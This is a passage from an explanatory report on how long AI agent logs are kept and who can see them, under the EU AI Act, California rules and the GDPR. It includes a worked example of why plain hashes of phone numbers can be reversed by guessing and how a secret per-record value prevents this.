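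Neither standard appears to be final. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international text had reached the final draft stage and the European one had just gone out for comment. A Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed both as under development in July. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, already lists the international standard as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but doesn't report its publication. EN 18229-1 is due to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties for hiring systems begin.

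### California's rule for employers

The California Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They require employers to keep applications, personnel records and "automated-decision system data" for at least four years. That data includes what the employer enters into the system and what the system produces.

If Costa had applied for a job in California, the employer would have to keep any confidence score the hiring agent produced. But the retention rule doesn't require the agent to produce a score or a list of doubts. The AI Act requires the system to create logs but lets companies delete them after a fairly short time, whereas California's rule requires employers to keep existing data for much longer. The California rule would probably be more useful to an applicant who sues after two years.

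### Permanent logs and deletion

Long retention conflicts with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. It also lets people ask for false data to be corrected and, in many cases, for their data to be deleted. But TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a trade article for security managers, advises that compliance logs should allow additions and no other changes.

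Despite the right to deletion, an organisation can keep data that the law requires it to keep or that it needs for legal claims. During the Act's six-month minimum retention period, a company could therefore usually refuse to delete a log that Article 19 or 26 covers. After that, the company needs another reason to keep the personal data in the log.

The two sets of rules can also conflict over irreversible harm. The European draft standard requires companies to keep logs until they can identify and attribute such harm, which may take years. This requirement might not help with the Norvik payment, because the draft counts property damage as harm only if it can affect someone's health or fundamental rights.

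The usual remedy is to split the record in two. Suppose Ruiz finally reaches Norvik. The payment rule requires a record of the number she dialled and the name of the person who answered, both of which can be personal data. The company puts these details in an ordinary database and only their hash in the permanent log. It can later delete the details without breaking the hash chain, because the log never contained them.

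### Why a plain hash can be reversed

A hash function can't run backwards, but anyone can run it forwards on a list of guesses. Suppose the permanent log contains the SHA-256 hash of an eight-digit phone number. Someone who wants the number calculates the hash of 00000000, then 00000001, and so on, until one matches. There are only 100 million possibilities. At ten million guesses per second, which is realistic for an ordinary computer, trying them all takes

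100,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10 seconds

Many values in an agent's log are even easier to guess:

| Hashed value | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| "Approved" or "refused" | 2 | Almost none |
| Date of birth in the past 100 years | About 36,500 | 0.004 seconds |
| Eight-digit phone number | 100 million | 10 seconds |
| Ten-digit phone number | 10 billion | 17 minutes |
| Eight-digit number with a 128-bit secret | About 3.4 × 10⁴⁶ | About 10³² years |

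The last row shows the solution. Before hashing, the software generates a random value r and joins it to the phone number:

log entry = SHA-256(r, phone number)

The company stores r with the phone number in the deletable database. While both exist, it can reveal them to an auditor, who recalculates the hash and compares it with the log. Once the company deletes both, a person who correctly guesses the phone number can't confirm the guess.

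This works only if r is secret. Some systems store a random value, called a salt, openly beside the hash. That stops an attacker from using one precomputed table against many records, but the attacker can still include the salt in every guess and recover one phone number in ten seconds. Each record also needs its own r. If the software used one secret for the whole log, the same phone number would always produce the same hash, and readers could see which records concerned the same person. If the company destroyed that secret to make one person's records unreadable, it would affect everyone else's records too.

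Deleted data can survive in backups and in copies given to auditors, so the company has to track them. According to VDE's summary of the draft standard, outside parties may receive logs only if they can guarantee to delete them when they no longer need them.

In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European data protection authorities, warned that someone who knows the range of possible inputs to a plain hash can run them through the hash function to find the original value. It treated hashing as pseudonymisation, which makes a person harder to identify, but data protection law generally still applies to the data. In draft guidelines on blockchains published in April 2025, its successor, the European Data Protection Board, advised as a general rule against storing personal data on a blockchain if this would conflict with data protection principles.

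A secret random value therefore reduces the risk but doesn't automatically take the log outside the law. While the company holds r and the phone number, it can still link the hash to a person. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. An outside witness that receives only hashes may be such a recipient. But an entry with the exact time, the supplier's name and "spoke to the finance manager" may identify someone even without a phone number.

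Deletion also removes evidence. After the company deletes the details of the call, an auditor can see that an entry existed but can't check what it contained. A dishonest company could use privacy as an excuse to delete the details of an improper payment. The permanent log should therefore record the date of each deletion, the retention rule that required it and the person responsible. The company should also suspend deletions as soon as a dispute begins.

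### Who can see the records

Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data. When a decision is fully automated and has significant effects, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on the case of a woman whose mobile phone operator had refused her a contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. For the same reason, a raw trace of a hiring agent's run would probably not give Costa an adequate explanation. A short record of the evidence and the checks would be a better basis for one.

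Giving someone access to a log can conflict with the privacy of the people named in it. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer who had also worked at the bank wanted to know which staff had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why they had done so, but not who they were, unless he needed their names to exercise his rights. A company's log can therefore name the owner of each step for internal use, but the company may have to remove the names before giving a copy to an outsider. Names are much easier to remove if they are in separate fields than if they are in a free-text note.

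Public authorities have stronger powers. Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents created under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the company if necessary. These bodies can ask for the documents in accessible language and a machine-readable format. An equality body might use them to compare hundreds of rejections and find a pattern that Costa couldn't see in her own case. The law offers Ruiz less. She could ask for her personal data, but none of these provisions clearly entitles her to the list of known software faults, which proved important in the Horizon case.

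### The cost of full traces

Storing traces is cheap. The coding traces that Deshpande and colleagues collected averaged more than 600,000 tokens, or about 2.4 megabytes of text at four bytes per token. A company that stored one such trace for each of 400 invoices a day would collect about 350 gigabytes a year. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's traces would cost about $7 a month. Saving the full input to every model call makes the log larger because it repeats a lot of text, but even a log 25 times larger would cost about $175 a month.

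The other burdens of logging are greater. The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging adds complexity and can slow the AI system down. Organisations also have to protect the traces, remove other people's data before answering access requests, and read the traces after an incident. Reading them has been very expensive for OpenAI. Full traces may also contain passwords and private messages that nobody needed to keep.

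A sensible compromise is to keep full traces for a limited period, such as a year, and a short record for longer. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Australian breach, so even the six-month minimum would have been long enough. But many disputes over Horizon began years after the transactions, so traces deleted after a year would not have helped the subpostmasters involved. The short record should therefore include the evidence references, the conditions and the approvals in enough detail to be understood without the full trace.

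### Evidence on actual practice

Laws and standards set out what companies should keep, but there is much less good evidence of what they do keep. TechTarget cites a survey of 3,466 senior business leaders by Google Cloud, which sells AI agents. More than half said their organisations had deployed agents, and 39% said they had more than ten in production. These figures cover adoption and spending, and don't show whether any of the organisations could reconstruct a decision.

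The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic project, is more independent. It examined 30 widely used agents, mainly through public documents, and found that most developers disclosed little about safety and evaluation. But disclosure is a poor guide to logging, because a developer that keeps good logs and publishes nothing about them looks the same as one that keeps none.

The gaps that Dai and colleagues found in agent frameworks are stronger evidence, but they don't show what deployers keep either, because deployers may add their own logs.

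A useful survey would ask a random sample of companies to produce the records for one agent decision from three months earlier. Researchers could then check whether the records included the evidence, the approval and the owner, and how long each company took to find them. This would be harder than sending out a questionnaire, but a manager filling in a questionnaire can tick "we keep audit logs" without ever having tried to use one.
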